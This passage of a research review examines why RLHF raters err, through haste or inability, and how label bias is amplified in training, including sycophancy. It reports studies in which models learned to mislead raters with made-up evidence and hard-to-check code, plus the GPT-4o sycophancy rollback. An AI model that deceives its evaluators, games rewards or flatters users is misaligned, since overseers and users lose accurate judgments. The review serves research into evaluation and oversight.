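The method has a more serious problem with hasty judgments. A low threshold a also makes raters faster, because they decide on less evidence. Suppose r is 0.5. A careful rater with a = 1 picks A 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units on average, while a hasty rater with a = 0.5 picks A 62% of the time and takes 0.24 units. If the developer assumes that both have the same threshold, the formula gives a preference of 0.5 for the careful rater and 1.0 for the hasty one, so the hasty rater's preference appears twice as strong. If that rater chose the fluent answer at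 a glance, the method would count the choice as especially strong evidence.

### Training losses that expect some wrong labels

Instead of finding the bad labels, a developer can train the reward model on the assumption that some of them are wrong. A simple version supposes that a share ε (epsilon) of labels are flipped at random:

loss = −ln[(1 − ε)·σ(Δ) + ε·σ(−Δ)]

As before, Δ is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Suppose the reward model scores the rejected answer 5 points higher, so Δ is −5. The ordinary loss is 5.01, but with ε = 0.1 it falls to 2.25, so a careless click has less influence.

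This works against random mistakes but can worsen mistakes that raters share. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred a fluent but wrong answer, and an ordinary reward model learned a gap of 0.41 in its favour. With ε = 0.1, the loss treats that 60% as a true preference of 62.5% reduced by random flips, since 0.9 × 62.5% + 0.1 × 37.5% = 60%. The gap in favour of the wrong answer therefore grows to 0.51.

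Sun and colleagues show why the ordinary Bradley-Terry model has the same weakness. They describe each rater as adding a personal bias to each answer's true value and choosing the answer with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the differences between these biases are random and centred on zero. But if fluency raises almost everyone's opinion of an answer, the reward model will learn that boost as part of the answer's value.

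Researchers have proposed training a classifier to predict whether an answer will win, because a developer choosing the best answer needs only to rank the answers correctly, not to know their exact rewards. They compared this approach with Bradley-Terry at six levels of label noise, in more than 12,000 runs, and present it as an effective and more flexible alternative. It still depends on the labels favoring the better answer on average.

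### AI models as raters

A more radical alternative is to get most of the labels from AI raters instead of people. AI raters don't get tired, and they can be more accurate than individual people, as they were in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

AI raters may also benefit more than crowdworkers from a well-designed protocol. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Scoring each quality separately significantly improved the AI raters' judgments, particularly of factual accuracy, but not the crowdworkers'.

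But AI raters have strong biases of their own. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, and the judges prioritized style over factuality and safety. The small open judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested were also easily swayed by style when they compared answers. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to test that for the particular judge and task.

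Some of these biases probably come from human labels. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that widely used preference models favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that a significant bias can arise even when biased examples make up less than 1% of the training data. An AI rater trained on hurried choices can therefore reproduce their biases at scale. Averaging a hundred votes from the same model doesn't remove an error that all the votes share.

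Replacing people entirely with AI raters would also lose corrections like those that unassisted raters made in the study by Shi and colleagues. Sending people only the items the AI is unsure about would recover some of those corrections.

Developers also need human labels to check AI raters, and hurried labels can lead them to choose a worse one. Suppose the human labels in a test set are right 70% of the time. An AI rater that is always right will agree with them on 70% of pairs, while one that has learned the human raters' preference for fluent answers might agree on 85%. A developer who picks the AI rater with the highest agreement will then pick the less accurate one.

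### What a correction can't recover

All these corrections depend on information that is in the labels or that someone adds later. Suppose no rater works out the child's dose, and 60% choose the fluent answer because it is friendly and thorough. They would have voted the same way if 450 mg had been the right dose, so no correction based on the votes alone can identify the right dose.

A length term might still help. If it lowered the fluent answer's share to 50%, the reward model would learn no preference from this pair instead of a wrong one. But the model can learn to prefer the plain answer only if someone does the multiplication. If a few raters did, the developer could give their votes more weight, but would first need a way to identify them.

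A correction also has to target a bias that someone has noticed and can measure. An expert-sounding tone is harder to measure than length, and a bias that nobody has noticed stays in the rewards.

Defenders of quick labels can reply that a new protocol needs gold labels too. Without them, a developer can't tell whether raters with a rubric choose better answers or only different ones. If the developer must pay experts to check 500 pairs anyway, those pairs can also reveal unexpected biases in the quick votes. The developer can look for whatever the mistaken votes have in common and correct for it across the whole dataset.

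This is a good reply to anyone who judges a protocol by agreement alone. But gold labels are less useful for correcting labels afterwards than for testing a protocol that gets raters to check facts. Once the developer has shown that such a protocol works, raters who follow it gather new evidence about every pair they judge, whereas a correction applies only an average pattern. If the 500 pairs show that raters overrate long answers, the developer can lower the rewards of long answers, but this will also penalise those that are long because they are thorough and correct.

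## Whether raters err from haste or from inability

Gold labels can show that raters chose the wrong answer, but not why. A rater who approves the 450 mg dose may be able to multiply 15 by 20 but not have bothered. More time or better pay could fix that. But if the rater doesn't know what the leaflet says, or is judging a proof they can't follow, another ten minutes won't help much. The developer then needs raters who know more, or tools and AI assistance that make the mistake easier to see.

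Casper and colleagues call carelessness a tractable problem, and missing information too, because developers can supply it. But they class people's vulnerability to being misled as a fundamental limit of RLHF. Nobody can remove human fallibility entirely, and training pushes the chat model to exploit what remains.

### Why one time limit can't separate the two

Suppose a rater accepts an answer unless they find an error in it, and finds a given error within t minutes with this probability:

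P(found by time t) = c · (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here c is the share of errors the rater would find with unlimited time, and τ (tau) is larger when the search is slower. A hasty rater stops while the curve is still rising, whereas a rater who lacks the ability to find the errors has a low c.

| Rater | c | τ | Errors found in 3 minutes | Errors found in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able but short of time | 0.90 | 10 minutes | 23% | 86% |
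| Quick but out of their depth | 0.24 | 1 minute | 23% | 24% |

In the first three minutes, both raters miss 77% of the errors, so a developer who has tried only a three-minute limit can't know whether to pay for more time or for different raters.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. For the reading task, they took questions from QuALITY and kept only the right option and the most tempting wrong one. A small model, Llama-2-7B, picked an option and argued for it. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. For the programming task, another small model wrote solutions to algorithm problems. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could write their own tests and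 run the code. The gold labels were QuALITY's answer key and the programming benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

The raters were fairly skilled. The reading team had 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the programming team had ten students with experience in Python. Wen and colleagues had initially hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, and dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a trial round. They paid $3 for a correct reading judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programming, they paid between $1 and $9 per judgment, depending on accuracy and stated confidence.

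They trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the general one from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two tests correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The gold labels correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

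| Task and reward | Change in how often raters approved | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The false positive rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so their rise can't be explained by a change in which problems it failed. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model's training, so the result didn't depend on a few gullible people.

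Raters accepted 65% to 70% of the trained model's wrong answers on the reading task. Random guessing would have led them to accept half, so running out of time and guessing can't be the whole explanation. The model's arguments must have pulled them towards the wrong option. The original model's arguments were often inconsistent or cited irrelevant evidence, while the trained model's were consistent and used more convincing made-up evidence, including plausible statistics.

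### What the time records show

Raters didn't put in less effort when they judged the trained models. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained. When judging programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Low pay doesn't explain the errors either, since even a wrong reading judgment earned the equivalent of $30 an hour.

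But raters who used nearly all their time may have needed more. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 720 words in three minutes, less than a fifth of a typical QuALITY passage. Pang and colleagues' readers answered such questions well without a time limit, so the raters in this experiment could probably have answered many of them with more time. However, Pang and colleagues' readers didn't have a model arguing for the wrong option.

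The programming results fit either explanation. If raters would eventually have found every error (c = 1), the false positive rates imply a τ of about 8 minutes before training and 14 minutes after. Raters would then need about 16.5 minutes, instead of 10, to return to a false positive rate of 29.6%. If training instead made some errors impossible for the raters to find, that much extra time might not be enough.

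The way raters checked programs suggests that skill mattered too. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure let a rater see that it had left out a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but its structure was hard to follow, so the rater wrote three tests, all of which it passed. With another ten minutes, this rater might have written more tests of the same kind. Finding the bug may have required a different kind of test, and writing one takes some knowledge of how such programs fail.

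A further experiment shows that the time limit alone doesn't produce the rise in the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues trained models with the gold labels as the reward and had people judge their answers to a sample of 160 problems. The models answered correctly more often, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. So the rise depended on what the training rewarded, though the time limit may still have made raters more likely to accept misleading answers.

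The programming bonuses also hid some evidence of inability. A rater who claimed full confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one who chose "unsure" earned $2. A rater with no idea would therefore average $5 by flipping a coin and claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" and warn against reading the confidence scores as probabilities. But a researcher studying whether raters lack ability would want them to admit when they can't tell.

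### Labels made without a time limit

The task-specific reward model seems to offer evidence against haste as the cause of raters' errors, because the chat model learned to exploit it even though it was trained on verdicts from people who had no time limit. Those verdicts came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Its raters spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, or more than nine minutes each on average, reading transcripts of at most 900 words.

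These raters weren't allowed to read the stories, though. Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether people can supervise an AI model that knows more than they do, so the raters saw only the models' arguments, with a mark beside each quotation that a program had matched to the text. They were right 78% of the time when one model argued for a single option, which was wrong in half the cases, and 88% when two models argued for opposite options. People averaged 60% without any arguments. The raters' mistakes may therefore come from a lack of information rather than ability, and Casper and colleagues would call that a tractable problem.

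The reward model may not have seen the passage either. Wen and colleagues list its inputs as the question, the options, and the model's answer with its argument. If the list is complete, the reward model could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. Untimed labels can clearly be exploitable under these conditions, but labels from people who had both the time and the text might be harder to exploit.

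The training itself is also in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the three settings and found no evidence there for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading answers.

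This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, especially since the one attempt at a corrected version failed to reproduce it. It matters less for why raters err, because trained and well-paid people accepted the misleading answers, however those answers came about.

### Judging style without the knowledge to judge substance

An earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), found a similar gap between ratings and ability in open models trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowdworkers compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's own, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

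Results on targeted tests were very different. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after the imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had learned ChatGPT's style instead. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

Gudibande and colleagues say that crowdworkers can miss such errors without "domain expertise or significant time investments", so inability and haste both remain possible explanations. They had already removed coding prompts because they didn't think crowdworkers could review them reliably, so they evidently took inability seriously. GPT-4's ratings also followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', even though the incentive to work faster for higher hourly pay doesn't apply to GPT-4. However, its preferences may come from training on hurried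 human labels.

The ratings weren't necessarily wrong. The 255 prompts had no gold labels, and the tests covered different tasks. On a prompt that mainly called for a well-organised reply, an imitation model might really have matched ChatGPT.

### What a short training can change

If raters lack a skill, a developer can try to teach it. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a model. Untrained raters were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2, but only 49.9% when it was the newer GPT-3. They weren't extremely rushed, since the intended rate of $10 an hour allowed about a minute and a half for each text of a little over 100 words, including a written explanation.

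The researchers then tried three kinds of training on new raters: a list of what to look for, three practice texts with explained answers, and three practice pairs of human and machine texts. The practice texts worked best, raising accuracy to 55%. The improvement was significant overall, but not within any one of the three kinds of text.

The practice texts did change what raters paid attention to. In samples of their explanations, the share of reasons about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. Raters also became more confident, giving a "definitely" verdict 65% of the time instead of 50%. So a short training can shift raters' attention from form to content and make them more confident without making them much better at the task.

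*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) suggests that the skill takes longer to acquire. Four people who had rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 56.7% of AI-written articles as AI-written, but also 52.5% of human-written ones. Five people who often used AI for writing flagged 92.7% of the AI-written articles and 3.3% of the human-written ones. If half the articles were AI-written, the inexperienced group would be about 52% accurate and the experienced group about 95%. The groups were tiny, and the experienced people may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

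Raters can score near chance on a task that people can learn to do. In this comparison, some people had learned to see clues in machine text that others missed, although spotting machine text isn't the same as choosing the better answer. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers also became more accurate with practice, so what looks like inability in a new team may be partly inexperience.

### Experts against crowds

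Recent comparisons mostly find that crowdworkers judge differently from experts, but they rarely show why. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers classified texts from published studies and agreed with the human coders less than AI models did. The researchers gave each person only 20 texts per study to avoid fatigue, and blocked copying and pasting to make consulting a chatbot harder.

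Two of these crowdworkers' labels for the same text were 10 percentage points more likely to differ when the human coders had split over that text than when they had been unanimous. So the crowdworkers were responding to the content, not simply clicking at random, but they either read less closely than the coders or understood the categories less well.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a similar gap for replies to people in distress. In some conversations, one crowdworker thought a reply dismissed the person's feelings while another thought it validated them. The experts never disagreed in that way about the same conversations. The researchers suggest that the crowdworkers "lacked nuance or insufficiently considered conversational context". Lacking nuance would be a lack of skill, but insufficient attention to context could easily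 be haste.

Crowdworkers judge facts better when they can look things up. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a collection of studies on misinformation, finds that their verdicts on public statements often match those of expert fact-checkers. The workers searched for evidence and consulted several sources, and those who wrote better justifications also tended to be more accurate. Ordinary people seem able to check many facts if the task gives them the means and a reason to.

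On the other hand, experts with plenty of time can still miss errors or disagree. Even OpenAI's experienced code reviewers caught fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT did. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts, most with PhDs in computer science, ranked AI-written research reports three at a time. They spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set, yet two experts agreed on only 55.0% of pairs.

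Much of this disagreement was about ties. Hwang and colleagues say that agreement rises to 82.9% if cases where only one expert calls a tie get half credit. That figure can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise agreement to only 77.5%. If they gave full credit instead, the experts preferred opposite reports on about 17% of pairs. The researchers also found that people agree less when the systems are close in quality, as several of these were.

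Some of the disagreement came from different priorities, so extra time or knowledge will not settle it. When the experts rated relevance, coverage and citations separately, one expert's overall preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended more on citations.

The experts also reviewed cases where an AI judge's verdict on relevance differed from theirs. They switched to its verdict less often on questions they had written themselves, where their expertise was deeper, than on questions near their field. On their own questions, they more often called the difference subjective. A rater with only general knowledge may therefore agree with the AI partly because they can't tell when it is wrong.

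### An experiment that would settle the matter

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare raters of different ability. They also gave everyone the same time limit for a given task, so the experiment can't show whether more time, skill or information would have prevented the raters' errors.

A better test would use one set of questions and answers with gold labels, including many wrong answers that read well. Raters would judge the answers in eight conditions, combining a short or long time limit, ordinary or expert raters, and no help or a search tool with relevant quotations. Researchers could assign the time limits and the help at random. They can't do this with expertise, but they could train a random subset of the ordinary raters for several weeks.

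They would then train a separate copy of the same chat model on each condition's labels and have new raters, again in all eight conditions, judge each copy's answers to new questions. This second test would show which raters still catch mistakes after a model has learned what its raters approve, whereas judging only the original model's answers would show which raters catch ordinary mistakes.

| Result | Likely explanation |
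|---|---|
| Ordinary raters catch far more errors with more time alone | They were hurried |
| Experts catch far more at both time limits, and ordinary raters barely improve with time | Ordinary raters lacked the skill |
| Ordinary raters improve mainly when they have the search tool | They lacked information |
| Experts with time and tools still accept more wrong answers after training | The model has learned to hide errors that even good raters miss |

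The experiment would have to be large. Suppose extra time helps experts 10 percentage points more than it helps ordinary raters. With false positive rates near 50%, researchers would need nearly 800 independent judgments of wrong answers in each of the four combinations of time and expertise to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Wen and colleagues used 250 questions per task, and some of the answers were correct.

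A smaller study could start with the programming task and give new raters programs from the same trained model, with time limits of 10, 17 and 30 minutes. If the false positive rate fell from about 48% to 30% at 17 minutes and kept falling, the raters had mostly needed more time. If it stayed near 48% at 30 minutes, the next step would be to try better programmers or better tools.

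## Whether better labels change the trained model

A better rating protocol is worth paying for only if the chat model ends up writing better answers. Two training stages separate the labels from those answers, and they can amplify an improvement in the labels or erase it. In theory, a shift of a few percentage points in the labels can determine most of what the trained model writes. Few experiments have measured how a change in protocol affects the trained model's answers.

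### How training enlarges a small bias

In the last stage of RLHF, the chat model earns reward for its answers and pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the probability after training. Training tries to maximise the average, over the trained model's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

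where β is the strength of the penalty. Since r equals β · ln(exp(r/β)), this is the same as −β · ln[π/(π₀ · exp(r/β))]. Its average is highest when π is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), so the best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it cancels out when we compare two answers. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

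In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred a fluent wrong answer, and the reward model learned to score it 0.405 higher than the right one. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58, which is the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 raised to the tenth power. If the starting model gave the right and wrong answers equally often, the trained model gives the wrong one about 98% of the time. With β = 1, it would match the raters' 60–40 split.

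The table repeats the calculation for other splits, again with β = 0.1 and an even start:

| Raters who prefer the wrong answer | Reward gap in its favour | Its odds are multiplied by | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 58 | 98% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 45% | −0.201 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 40% | −0.405 | 0.017 | 2% |

Better labels matter most when they change which answer the majority of raters prefers. A protocol that lowers the share of raters choosing the wrong answer from 60% to 55% removes half of their bias, but the trained model still gives the wrong answer 88% of the time. Lowering the share from 55% to 45% cuts the model's error rate to 12%.

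The result also depends on the starting model. If it gives the wrong answer only 1% of the time, the same 0.405 gap raises this to 37%. If it never gives the wrong answer, training can't make that answer more common. The calculation also assumes that the reward model fits the votes exactly and that training reaches the optimum, so real models will usually change less.

Training can amplify a bias in this way even if it affects only a minority of labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters working under sustained stress may come to prefer more immediately comforting answers. Suppose this makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer in a fifth of the labels. Overall preference for that answer then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, and with β = 0.1 the trained model gives it 77% of the time.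 These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured such a shift in preference data. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the bias.

### When agreeing earns more reward than correcting

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same mathematics to sycophancy, meaning here the endorsement of a false belief that the user has expressed. For a given prompt, the paper divides the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. (The paper's own β is the inverse of the one used here.)

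When the penalty is strong, whether training increases agreement depends on which group has the higher average reward. When it is weak, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh the rest. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1.0, while 90% of agreeing answers get 0.5 and 10% get 2.0, for an average of 0.65. Starting from an even split, training with a strong penalty (β = 1) lowers agreement to 45%, but training with a weak one (β = 0.1) raises it to more than 99.9%. A developer who checked only the average rewards would expect sycophancy to fall in both cases.

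Shapira and colleagues also work out when labels give agreement a higher average reward than correction. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerous. The average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ −0.11, so corrections get a higher average reward even though most raters prefer agreement in nine of the ten pairs. A protocol that makes raters nearly unanimous about the worst errors could therefore help more than its effect on the number of correct labels suggests, at least when the penalty is strong.

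Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. A user who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that shares it, whereas an independent rater may not. If so, a developer could reduce the bias by having someone else label the answers, but the researchers didn't test this.

The experiments used public reward models that were already trained. In each prompt, the user asked a factual question and either suggested a wrong answer or doubted the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, and the reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but a model trained on these rewards would still learn to agree with many mistakes.

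The researchers then tried best-of-N sampling, in which a chat model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it had the higher average reward and rarer on the others. Much of this follows from the design, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, though the sorting used a different model's answers, which makes the test less circular. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting version. The researchers didn't vary the labels, so none of this shows that raters caused the tilt.

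Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that would stop training from increasing agreement. In the example with β = 0.1, it is about 0.77 reward points. They haven't trained a model with this penalty, and to apply it a developer would need to detect which prompts contain false beliefs and which answers endorse them. The penalty would also only keep agreement at the starting model's rate, whereas labels that reliably favour corrections could lower it.

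### What random mistakes do to training

Random mistakes only narrow the reward gap. If raters flip 25% of their choices, a gap of 0.85 in favour of the right answer falls to 0.41, so training still makes that answer more likely, but more slowly.

This reasoning assumes unlimited labels. When labels are limited, random mistakes lead the reward model to overrate some answers, and training then pushes the model toward those answers. At first, both the reward and the real quality rise. Past some point, the reward keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

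Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, studied whether better labels change the trained model, using simulated raters made from 13 combinations of OpenAI models and prompts. They compared label flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, trained a reward model on each set of labels, and used it for best-of-N sampling. The lowest rate that produced over-optimisation was 25%, which they reached by replacing half of the labels with coin flips. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' model of careless raters, this corresponds to someone who judges only half of the pairs carefully.

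The 25% figure comes from one small 2023 model and about 10,000 comparisons, so it isn't a general safety limit. With more labels, a higher error rate should be tolerable. For close comparisons, flipping a share ε of the labels multiplies the number of labels needed for the same precision by about 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 4 at a flip rate of 25% and about 11 at 35%.

Dubois and colleagues saw no over-optimisation when one consistent GPT-4 prompt supplied the labels, but the same prompt also judged the trained models. If it favoured long answers, the models would learn to write them and score higher for it. Testing a model against the source of its labels can reveal the effects of random mistakes in the labels, but not of mistakes that the labels and the judge share.

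The researchers also asked people to compare the trained models' answers with those of DaVinci-003, the older OpenAI model:

| Labels used for reinforcement learning | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters, 25% of labels flipped | 43% |
| One consistent GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Human raters | 55% |

Training on the consistent simulated labels improved the model, but training on the noisy ones did not. Noise may not fully explain the difference, because the 13 simulated raters that produced the noisy labels also used weaker models and different instructions. Human labels worked best, even though a human rater disagreed with the majority of the others about 35% of the time.

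The human result also has a weakness, because the judges came from the same group of crowdworkers that supplied the training labels. These workers earned $0.25 a pair and a median of $21 an hour, which implies that they spent about 43 seconds on each comparison. They preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and an answer with a list 69% of the time. After 40 steps of training on their labels, the average answer had grown from 278 characters to 683.

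One test question was "Who made Berlin?" The starting model credited the German people in a single sentence. The trained model wrote a short history that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck, Germany's chancellor, a mayor. Dubois and colleagues say it isn't clear whether such training improved their models' knowledge or faithfulness to the facts. The labels changed the model, but perhaps mostly in ways that a rater can notice in 43 seconds.

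Liu, Wang and colleagues cite 2024 studies in which noisy or flipped labels made trained models worse, and estimates that more than 20% of the labels in many datasets are noisy. That is close to the rate that caused problems in *AlpacaFarm*, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, because some apparent noise comes from people who prefer different answers.

### One reward model, three rating protocols

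The closest thing to a controlled test of protocols with human raters comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They started with a reward model trained on a small, filtered dataset. The same raters then labelled three further sets of pairs, each under a different protocol, and the researchers measured how much each set improved the reward model:

| What raters had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
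|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also AI-written attributes and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The attributes described the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer needed, much like a rubric. Under the full protocol, raters had to use a search engine for factual questions. They had an AI model run code and check the result. They could also consult AI assistants on other questions but had to make the final decision themselves.

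The three sets contained different pairs, and reward models trained on them before the new labelling differed in score by up to 0.6 points. The gain from the basic protocol is smaller than that, and the extra 0.7 points from the attributes and guidelines is barely larger. Only the gain from the full protocol clearly exceeds this difference, and practice may also have contributed to that gain if raters used the full protocol last.

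The full protocol combines several changes, so the experiment can't show whether search, AI assistance or running code mattered most. It does suggest that telling raters what to look for works better when they also have a way to check it. This fits the dosing example, where a guideline to check the dose helps only if the rater finds the right dose.

The benchmarks may also favour AI-assisted labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues say most benchmarks of this kind have synthetic or automatically generated labels. If AI assistants share mistakes with the models behind those labels, following their advice will raise the score without making the raters' labels more accurate. This risk is smaller on factual or checkable questions, because raters can test the advice.

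In a separate comparison, filtering labels with human raters raised the score by 2.3 points, while filtering them with a group of AI judges raised it by only 0.1. Giving the AI judges similar examples that people had already labelled added 0.9 points to the AI-only result. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the original dataset did not improve the reward model.

### From a benchmark score to a chat model

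A higher reward-model score doesn't guarantee a better chat model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that as scores on RewardBench, the most common test, rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on other benchmarks didn't consistently improve. They also cite studies in which RewardBench scores had little relation, or even an inverse relation, to the quality of the trained chat model.

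The researchers trained chat models with their finished reward models. After learning from example answers, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with their older reward model lowered this to 31.6, while the new one, of the same size, raised it to 40.9. Qwen2.5-7B improved with both, from 40.0 to 45.9 with the older reward model and to 52.3 with the new one. So the choice of reward model can determine whether reinforcement learning improves a chat model.

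But the new reward model learned from 26 million selected pairs, roughly 300 times as many as the older one, and AI judges had checked or relabelled many of those pairs. The researchers didn't train chat models with the three reward models from the protocol experiment. AI models score these four chat benchmarks, so the results don't show that people would find the answers more accurate.

The finished reward model was at least less sensitive to style. In RM-Bench's hard condition, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, the older 8-billion-parameter model picked the better answer 49.3% of the time and the new one 86.5%. Choosing the worse answer for its style is the kind of mistake hurried raters make, so the improvement is encouraging, though the quantity of data may explain as much of it as the protocol.

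### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave an unusually public example of what can happen when quick judgments enter training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

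According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said that this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". It also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

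A thumbs-up takes one click and usually comes before the user has acted on the answer. It also comes from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from that person make a model more sycophantic. Adding this second signal could reverse the effect of training. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the original signal scores corrections 0.3 points higher than agreeing answers, and the thumbs signal scores agreeing answers 0.5 points higher than corrections. If β = 0.1 and the model starts out agreeing half the time, training on the original signal alone lowers agreement to about 5%, while training on the sum of the two signals raises it to 88%.

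*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that before release, OpenAI told its testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. The article adds that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that the company launched it because of positive results from A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions. Users' quick reactions in those tests may have had the same bias as the thumbs data.

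No one has proven that the thumbs data caused the problem. A press report, *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*, says that OpenAI thought its efforts to "better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data" may have been part of the cause. Withdrawing the update reversed all of these changes at once, so the model's recovery doesn't show which one was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal. Even then, the result would only cover ratings from users, and paid raters who compare two answers might behave differently.

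### How far the evidence reaches

Researchers have followed some changes to the labels as far as a trained chat model, and others only as far as agreement between raters. The table gives the furthest outcome for each change, with results from earlier sections in brief:

| Change | Furthest outcome shown | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions about specific rules | Agreement | Agreement was 0.53, against 0.37 for a general question (Glaese and colleagues) | Raters can agree on a wrong verdict |
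| More time | Accuracy against gold labels | Untimed readers answered most of the questions that rushed readers missed (Pang and colleagues) | The task was reading comprehension |
| AI critiques | Accuracy against gold labels | Raters found 45% of hidden flaws, up from 27% (Saunders and colleagues) | Nobody trained a chat model on the assisted labels |
| Ratings combined with graded comparisons | Reward-model score | The score rose from 93.0 to 93.7 (*HelpSteer2-Preference*) | The gain is small |
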